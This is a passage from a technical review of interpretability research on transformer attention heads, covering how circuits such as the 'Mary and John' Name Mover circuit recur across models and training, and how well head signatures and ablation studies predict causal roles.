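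Individual heads changed their behaviour during training. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main successor head, L5H9, lost its successor behaviour just as L11H0 gained it. This behaviour moved from the middle of the model to its last layer within a single training run, which makes the poor match in depth between models less surprising.

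To test whether the algorithm survived such changes, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the "Mary and John" circuit in Pythia-160M at the end of training. Much like GPT-2 small's circuit, it detects the repeated name, passes this information on, and then chooses the answer. In the last step, copy suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that appeared earlier, work alongside the Name Movers. For each of the three steps, the researchers divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. The ratio stayed above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the others, over training and in models up to 2.8 billion parameters.

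They chose the heads afresh at each checkpoint, requiring each head to score at least 10% on the test for its type and to lower performance when ablated. The stable ratios therefore mean that some heads of each type always accounted for most of the performance, but which heads these were, and how many, may have changed. The 2026 experiments by He and colleagues on seeds of Pythia-160M are consistent with this, since the smallest set that switched the answer ranged from one to five heads.

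Tigges and colleagues also report that larger models have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for the task about years does. Pythia models share their training data and basic design, so the study can't show whether other families would develop the same circuits.

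### Name Movers in BLOOM and Qwen

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the "Mary and John" circuit in other families. They translated the sentences into Chinese and tested BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B in both languages. They also compared GPT-2 small with CPM, a model of the same design trained only on Chinese. The table gives the number of heads in each class, using Wang and colleagues' counts for GPT-2 small. The counts for BLOOM and Qwen include heads used in either language.

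| Class | GPT-2 small | CPM | BLOOM-560M | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | not listed | 5 | 6 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 or more |
| Induction | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Name Mover | 3 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Four classes recur in all four models, and only the backup heads have no reported counterpart in the other models. Finding backup heads requires removing the regular Name Movers, so the other models may have backup heads that the lists don't include.

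The labels are based on tests of the heads' functions, not just on analogy with GPT-2. Zhang and colleagues used path patching to find heads that affected the answer, then used Wang and colleagues' tests to check their functions. When they removed CPM's S-Inhibition head, for example, the model's Name Movers began to promote both names. But the list of possible classes came from GPT-2, so a head with a new function could only be assigned to an existing class or left unlabelled.

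Yamagiwa and colleagues scored the heads in the same models, which allows a partial check of Zhang and colleagues' labels. In BLOOM, all five heads labelled as previous-token heads are among the ten strongest of that type, but only four of the ten labelled as induction heads are among the ten strongest induction heads. In Qwen, three of six previous-token heads and four of seven induction heads are in the top ten for their type. The labels could still be right, because a circuit for one task need not use the strongest heads. However, the duplicate-token label for BLOOM's L7H8 is doubtful, because that head has the model's highest score for attending to its own position (0.92) and isn't among the ten strongest duplicate-token heads.

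The counts in Yamagiwa and colleagues' lists don't show whether previous-token and induction heads are equally common in BLOOM and Qwen, because they added these heads from the ten highest scorers of each type. BLOOM therefore has exactly ten of both. Qwen has nine induction heads because the other head in its top ten, L20H7, was already labelled a Negative Name Mover.

CPM's circuit has no Negative Name Movers, but it does have a copy suppression head, which helps the model by lowering the logit of the repeated name. Copy suppression heads help in Pythia as well. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 also suppresses copies, but there it lowers the logit of the right answer and counts as a Negative Name Mover. Heads that perform much the same operation can help or harm depending on which name the rest of the model has already promoted, so they would be grouped together if classified by operation but not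 by causal role.

### What counts as a head in newer designs

In models with grouped-query attention, groups of heads share keys and values, so it isn't obvious whether to count heads or groups. Each layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 14 heads but two sets of keys and values. In the usual layout, heads 0 to 6 share one set and heads 7 to 13 share the other. The nine induction heads on Yamagiwa and colleagues' list then belong to three groups, with four heads in L11, three in L9 and two in L16. This makes sense because an induction head needs keys that carry information about the previous token, and any head in the group can use them. Induction heads are 2.7% of the model's 336 heads, but the groups containing them are 6.3% of its 48 groups.

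Shared weights also create ties in comparisons between heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues left Qwen out of their search for well-connected heads for this reason.

Some models, such as MiMo, mix full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, whose heads can attend to only a fixed number of recent tokens. A head with a window of 512 tokens cannot retrieve a sentence from 10,000 tokens back, and it cannot attend to the first token once that token has left the window. It can still pass a test for induction on a short repeated sequence. Relative depth does not reliably predict where retrieval heads will be in these models, because they can form only in the full-attention layers.

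Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with several alternatives and a router that chooses among them for each token, but they leave the attention heads as they are. Wu and colleagues found that Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, has the same retrieval heads as the ordinary model it came from. A mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch would be a stronger test.

Linear attention changes the head itself. A standard head compares each query with all earlier keys, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A linear head instead keeps a fixed-size matrix $S_t$ that summarises everything so far. In the simplest version, with $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ as the key, value and query at position $t$, the update and output are

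$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_t^\top q_t=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i\cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

The numbers $k_i\cdot q_t$ serve as attention weights, but they can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so attention entropy isn't defined for them and thresholds for induction or first-token scores lose their usual meaning. Researchers can still compare outputs or ablate the head.

### Choosing heads for linear attention

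Hybrid models usually replace whole layers with linear attention. *HydraHead* replaces individual heads, because heads in the same layer of Qwen3-1.7B contributed very unequally to answers about long texts. The layers' outputs changed gradually from one layer to the next, with no obvious boundary.

The method chooses heads by activation patching between a long prompt and a copy with a different answer, such as another number. It holds later attention outputs fixed so that other heads can't compensate. If $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the alternative, the head's importance is

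$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $m$ is 8 on the original prompt and −8 on the altered one, a head that lowers $m$ to 4 has an importance of 0.25. The method then uses path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones. It lowers the score of heads that matter on only a few of the tests, then combines the scores for retrieval and general ability. Finally, it ranks all the heads and keeps full attention for the highest-ranked ones.

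After the replacement, three stages of training teach the new heads first to imitate the old layers, then to imitate the whole model's predictions, and finally to handle longer texts. *HydraHead* kept full attention in 56 of 448 heads, a ratio of seven linear heads to one full-attention head. It performed about as well on long texts as a layer-by-layer hybrid with a ratio of three to one. Both had the same training set-up, so this is good evidence that choosing individual heads is useful.

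The designer chooses the number of full-attention heads to fit a budget, and the ranking of heads could be continuous, so the split between full-attention and linear heads isn't evidence that heads come in two kinds. The linear heads also had to learn to work without full attention, so they may no longer do what the heads they replaced did.

### Searching for types and matching clusters

Most of the evidence that types recur comes from searching each model for a type that researchers had already described. A large enough model will contain high scorers even if its heads have no distinct types. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 5,120 heads about 3.7. The number of heads can't easily explain induction scores near 0.99 on random tokens, but it is a concern for successor scores of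 33% or a cutoff of 10%. Searching for known types also can't find a type that exists only in the new model.

Clustering the heads of two models separately would give stronger evidence, because the groups would not depend on a list of types from GPT-2. Researchers could cluster the heads using signatures that both models share, such as how far back each head attends and how it responds to repeated tokens. They could then assign each head in the second model to the nearest cluster from the first, and use the adjusted Rand index to compare this grouping with the second model's own clusters.

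Existing work only partly answers this question. Katzy and colleagues' AP-MAE transferred between sizes of StarCoder2, but they never matched clusters of heads across the models. Pinier and colleagues searched 17 models for attention profiles taken from one Llama model, rather than clustering each model's heads separately. Pomerants and colleagues clustered the heads of two protein models separately and found similar groups, but they used features designed around behaviours they had already seen.

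## Does a head's group predict what happens when it is removed?

A head's group predicts its causal role if removing the group does more damage than removing similar heads outside it. The comparison heads should be equal in number and come from the same layers, because early heads may matter more than late ones regardless of group. The damage should also be mostly limited to the task the group is supposed to serve. Elhelo and Geva's best MAPS results nearly meet this standard, since removing 75 heads stopped Pythia 12B from naming capitals without affecting other relations. Katzy and colleagues' results fall short, because their classifier identified which heads mattered but not whether they helped or harmed.

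### Clustering heads by when they focus

*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tested whether clusters of heads based only on attention predict the effects of ablation. Xu used two ordinary ("dense") models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each model processed 2,000 natural texts and 2,000 synthetic ones that called for induction. Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight at one position in each text.

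Xu then replaced each weight with +1 if it was above that head's median and −1 if it wasn't. If a head's largest weights on four texts are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, its median is 0.45 and its record is +1, −1, +1, −1. Every head is therefore "focused" on half the texts, and heads differ only in which half.

The next step was to fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pair of heads a coupling $J_{ij}$. If $s_i$ is head $i$'s value on a text and $b_i$ is a constant for that head, then

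$$P(s_i=+1\mid\text{other heads})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2(b_i+\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij}s_j)\big)}$$

A positive coupling means that two heads tend to focus on the same texts even after controlling for all the other heads. Ordinary correlation doesn't control for them, so if heads B and C both follow head A, B and C will be correlated, but their coupling can be close to zero. Xu estimated the couplings with one logistic regression per head and applied spectral clustering to their absolute values, so two heads can also end up in the same group if one tends to focus on the texts that the other doesn't.

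It isn't clear that the Ising model's extra complexity was justified. In the two dense models, mutual information, a simpler measure that considers each pair of heads separately, agreed with existing labels about twice as well as the Ising model did.

### Removing the clusters

Xu chose one cluster per run, set the outputs of its heads to zero, and did the same with five random sets of heads of the same size. If $\Delta$ is the change in loss, the result is

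$$z=\frac{\Delta_{\text{cluster}}-\text{average of }\Delta_{\text{random}}}{\text{standard deviation of }\Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

Xu also computed $z$ for the change in accuracy and in the logit of the right token.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change with random heads | $z$ for loss | $z$ for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.97 |
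| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −1.16 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −9.9 |
| OLMoE, natural (637 texts) | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −0.22 |

All four clusters in the dense models passed Xu's test, although Xu calls the 25-head cluster's result a weak pass. On natural text, accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4% in OLMo and from 27.9% to 21.1% in Pythia. The five-head cluster consists of first-layer heads that attend to their own position. Removing these five raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer.

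OLMoE was harder to cluster. On natural text, its clusters had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.006 with the heads' labels. Xu suspected that the way heads work together depends on which experts the router chooses, and so divided the texts into four groups by those choices and clustered the heads separately for each group. In one group of 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191, compared with at most 0.151 in ten random divisions of the texts. But removing a 22-head cluster found this way lowered the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the others. So a cluster can reflect a real statistical pattern even when the model doesn't need the heads in it.

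### Weaknesses in the comparison

On the synthetic texts, Xu took the random heads from the same layers as the cluster. On natural text, Xu says only that they came from outside the cluster, so they were probably drawn from the whole model. The clusters were in the first two of OLMo's 16 layers and the first four of Pythia's 16. Early heads affect every later layer, so removing these clusters might have done more damage than removing random heads even if the clustering were meaningless. The two tests that matched layers gave much weaker results, with no $z$ beyond 2.7 on any measure.

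Five random sets are also very few. A cluster with no special role would do the most damage of the six sets one time in six. A standard deviation estimated from five sets is unreliable, and a small one can make $z$ very large. In OLMo's natural-text test, the standard deviation was only 0.043, and Xu acknowledges that this accounts for much of the $z$ of 36.4. Xu also writes that every successful dense test had at least one $z$ beyond 5, but neither of the synthetic tests did.

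The synthetic tests have a further problem. OLMo couldn't do the task even before the ablation. It predicted the right token 1% of the time, and its loss was 9.5, not much better than the 10.8 it would get by guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens. Removing heads raised the loss to 11.3, which is worse than guessing, but this is weak evidence about which heads carry out induction.

Xu also used labels to choose what to test. Xu picked the number of clusters that agreed best with labels from the earlier *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, then chose a cluster based partly on whether its labelled heads shared a label. The nine-head Pythia cluster seems to have contained only one labelled head, which would give it a perfect score for shared labels. Xu didn't remove the other clusters, so we can't tell whether they matter less. Xu also didn't check whether the damage in the dense models was specific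 to any task.

Xu recommends the logit of the right token as the main measure, but it can be misleading. In Pythia's natural-text test, this logit fell by 3.0, with a $z$ of −52.5, while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu suggests that later layers partly rebuilt what the cluster had contributed. A simpler explanation is that a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by 3 leaves the loss unchanged. For the loss to rise so little, the other logits that matter must have fallen by almost as much as the right one. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of damage.

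The clusters also depend on the text. When the same model's heads were clustered on synthetic and on natural texts, the two clusterings had an adjusted Rand index between 0.00 and 0.15. A head therefore has no fixed cluster that could predict its causal role in general.

### Importance before and after the pattern forms

Xu also tested whether heads become important when their attention patterns form. Xu took heads that had a label at the end of training and measured their selectivity (which must be at least 30 for a label) and the effect of removing them at earlier checkpoints.

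In OLMo, the heads that later became first-token heads had a selectivity for the first token of only 0.6 after 2 billion tokens of training, but removing them already lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads did ($z=-6.1$). The result in Pythia at the same point was similar but weaker. In OLMoE, selectivity jumped from about 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion tokens, but the effect of removal on accuracy hardly changed ($z$ went from −6.1 to −5.8).

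After 1 billion tokens, previous-token heads in Pythia had a selectivity of 74 and a participation ratio of 32, but removing them lowered the loss and had no clear effect on accuracy. This may be because nothing used their output yet. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads, form soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models.

Xu describes the first-token result as function appearing before form. But the labels come from the end of training, so the heads could have had a different role at 2 billion tokens. They might have mattered more in that role than they did as first-token heads.

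### Three signatures that predicted poorly

TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines the three heads in each layer that move information between columns. In one task, the model predicted $a\cdot b+c$ from the columns $a$, $b$ and $c$. Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer had almost the same attention entropy on this task, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing head 0 had almost no effect, but removing head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any head elsewhere in the model.

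This pair is a useful counterexample because the heads are in the same layer. But it shows only that entropy is a poor predictor, since the two heads could have been reading different columns.

Head 2 in the first layer and head 2 in layer 16 (counting from 0) are separate heads that happen to share a number, although Gupta and colleagues also report that head 2's importance moves from one layer to the other on a harder task with 50 columns. The first-layer head remained important on that task, with an effect of 0.066, compared with 0.074 for the layer-16 head.

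Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known links between genes and the genes they regulate. If this ranking predicted causal role, removing the top heads should have made the model worse at predicting which genes respond when an experiment suppresses another gene. The results are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

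| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Only removing the random heads did significant damage. Kendiukhov concludes that the information is spread redundantly over the network. But the AUROC of 0.704 matches an earlier result based on attention in layer 13 of 18, so the ablation test probably used that layer too. If so, removing heads from later layers couldn't have changed the score, which would explain why removing all of layer 14 left it exactly the same. The links between genes were easiest to recover from late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads were probably too late to affect the score, while some of the random heads were early enough. This would also fit Kendiukhov's finding that the top heads changed the model's final output 23 times as much as random heads did.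 The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked heads are unimportant.

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave mixed results. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, took six of its 60 layers, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small interface around them to do tasks such as copying strings of bits and adding binary numbers. Bektursun then removed each of the 192 heads in turn. Separately, each head got a "copying" score for how strongly it attended to matching words in 95 English sentences. (This score doesn't measure what the head writes.)

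Five heads ranked first or second in importance on at least one of four tasks. Four of the five were among the 38 heads with the highest copying scores, which would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. But all four were in layers 26 and 27, so the overlap may be partly because important heads and heads with high copying scores are both common in those layers.

A test within layer 26 supports this doubt. Bektursun trained an agent that used only this layer to control a simulated robot, then removed each of its 32 heads. Removing heads with higher copying scores tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.37 between score and damage. Head 28 was an exception. It had a high copying score, and removing it lowered the agent's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while removing a head with a low copying score lowered it to 46.7%. However, removing a head from this layer lowered the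 rate by 25.9 points on average, so the comparison head mattered less than average. When Bektursun instead chose a comparison head with an output matrix of similar size, removing head 28 did only 1.2 times as much damage. The robot task also differs from the four tasks in the first test, which could explain part of the disagreement.

Other signatures have also been weak predictors of a head's effect on the model. Opiełka and colleagues found that few of the heads ranked highest by RSA were also ranked highest by patching, and Bali and colleagues found that a head's stability across refits was only weakly related to its importance.

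### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores are related, because heads in one set typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

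To separate the effects of the two types, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average, and tested the model on a question that followed ten solved examples of a task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did far more. Removing induction heads without keeping the top function-vector heads did more damage than removing random heads. Earlier studies may therefore have credited induction heads with effects that came from heads belonging to both types.

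The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect: their score comes from activation patching, so it already measures a causal effect, whereas the induction score measures only attention. Yin and Steinhardt computed the function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured the damage on 19 others. The result shows that heads with a causal effect on some tasks also matter on similar ones, but not that a signature without any causal measurement would predict the damage as well.

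The result also depends on how one measures learning from context. Olsson and colleagues had measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

Olsson and colleagues found that, by that measure, removing most *other* heads seemed to improve learning from context. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.5 at the 500th, a difference of 0.5. If removing a head raises these losses to 5.0 and 4.2, the difference grows to 0.8, even though the model has become worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from context or in the usual way, so context contributes more when the usual way is damaged.

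Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether raising induction scores makes induction heads more important. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on natural text, either alone or mixed with strings of 20 random tokens repeated twice. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute. The repeated strings raised induction scores but didn't reliably help the models learn from examples.

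Sabry and Belz then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer. This harmed learning from examples more than removing random heads from the same layers did, so the induction score predicted importance to some extent. But the relative damage was greatest in the models trained only on natural text, which had lower scores. Sabry and Belz think the repeated strings produced extra induction heads that could compensate for the removed ones. A high score on its own therefore doesn't mean that the model depends on the head.

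### Heads that seem inactive

Predicting which heads a model can do without may be easier than predicting which ones a task needs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested their 12 inactivity scores by zeroing the heads that each score flagged in 14 models. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original:

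| Model | Chosen by first-token attention | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The results in the last column are somewhat inflated, because they use whichever of 11 scores did best for each model. But one of those scores, the average output norm divided by the average for the layer, was the best for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three for 13.

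A head with a tiny output is safe to remove because setting a tiny vector to zero changes little. Strong attention to the first token is a less direct sign that a head can be removed, because it predicts a small output only if the first token's value vector is small. OLMo-2 may also have few heads that attend strongly to the first token. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 7.7% of a head's attention, and a head at that level would hardly count as a first-token head elsewhere. The threshold also varied widely between datasets, reaching 26.5% on another test, while the threshold for output norm stayed between 0.44 and 0.47.

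Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the inactive heads separately for each input, so a head could be inactive on one question and active on the next. Their results therefore don't identify a fixed group of inactive heads. MMLU also requires only a single answer to each multiple-choice question, and heads that look unnecessary there might matter for writing a long text.

### How ablation can mislead

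A prediction can also fail because of the ablation rather than the signature. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, 88% without head A, 88% without head B, and 30% without both. Removing one head at a time would make both look dispensable. A common standard for judging explanations requires that removing important parts does a lot of damage and removing unimportant parts does little. Kadem and Zheng point out that this makes sense only if each part has the same effect whatever else is present, which isn't true of A and B.

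Heads A and B may always do the same job. In other cases, a later head changes its behaviour when an earlier one is missing, as Wang and colleagues' Backup Name Movers do. Removing a whole group at once reveals redundancy within it, but heads outside the group can still compensate. *HydraHead* prevents this by holding the outputs of later heads at their normal values. This measures what a head contributes in normal operation, whereas ordinary ablation measures how much worse the model performs without it when later heads can compensate. A signature could predict one of these measurements well and the other poorly.

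The Gemma study shows how much a head's importance can depend on what surrounds it. In one version of the interface, head 2 in layer 27 was the most important head for recalling paired items, and removing it raised the error rate by 0.097. With a retrained interface, Bektursun removed all four high-scoring heads, including this one, and the error rate rose only from 0.05 to 0.07. Gemma's own weights were the same both times, so any signature computed from them would have been too.

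Zero ablation can also do damage unrelated to the head's function, as Wang and colleagues warned. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with averages, zeros and the output of another random head, and reached the same conclusions each time. Xu used only zeros and warns that another method might change the contrast between dense and mixture-of-experts models.

In Xu's natural-text results, removing random heads *lowered* the loss on average in all three models, which is unexpected for well-trained models. The high initial losses may explain this. OLMo had a loss of 6.0 but was right 28% of the time, so its loss on the remaining texts must have averaged about 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03% for the right token. When a model is this confident in wrong answers, damage that makes it less confident can lower the loss without making it right more often.

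This could also explain the result for OLMoE. Its loss improved most on the texts it had predicted worst, and its accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Xu concludes that the removed heads mostly added noise, but they may have done something useful that the loss on these texts didn't measure.

### Sorting heads by causal effect

If signatures predict causal roles poorly, an alternative is to classify heads by those roles directly. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust all the gates together to minimise

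$$-\sum\log P(y\mid x,G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_h\log\frac{G_h}{1-G_h}$$

The first term is the model's loss on the right answers $y$. The second is a gentle push on every gate, limited so that it can't overpower the first. With a positive $\lambda$ it pushes gates towards 1, and with a negative $\lambda$ towards 0. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once each way, calling the results $G^+$ and $G^-$, and compare them:

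| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | worse performance |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ | better performance |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | no change |

A head whose gate ends at 0.95 under one push and 0.10 under the other has an irrelevance score of $0.95\times0.90$, or about 0.86. Its gate goes wherever the second term pushes it. A facilitating head's gate stays open even when the push is towards 0, because closing it would raise the loss.

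Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used three kinds of task (syntax, common sense and mathematics) and fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each. They then switched heads on and off in order of their scores, and the effects on the probability of the right answer matched the table. Mathematics had the largest share of facilitating heads (those scoring at least 0.5), at 52.6%, compared with 25.6% for syntax.

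The classes were much less stable than these averages suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of heads in each class were:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

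On syntax, the two "at least one" columns add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of heads fell into each class at least once over the ten fits, even though the model and the task were the same each time.

Counting the heads that fall in a group in all ten fits, or in at least one, exaggerates the instability. If each fit had a 10% chance of misclassifying a head, 65% of heads would be misclassified at least once in ten fits, and only 35% of the truly facilitating heads would be classified as facilitating in all ten. But errors at that rate can't account for the syntax results. About a quarter of heads were classified as facilitating in a typical fit, so roughly 9% should have been facilitating in all ten, but only 1.4% were.

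Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Whether a head matters then depends on which other heads are active, so no signature of that head alone could fully predict the effect of removing it. A signature could predict more in the mathematics results, because about a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B were needed regardless of which set the fit found.
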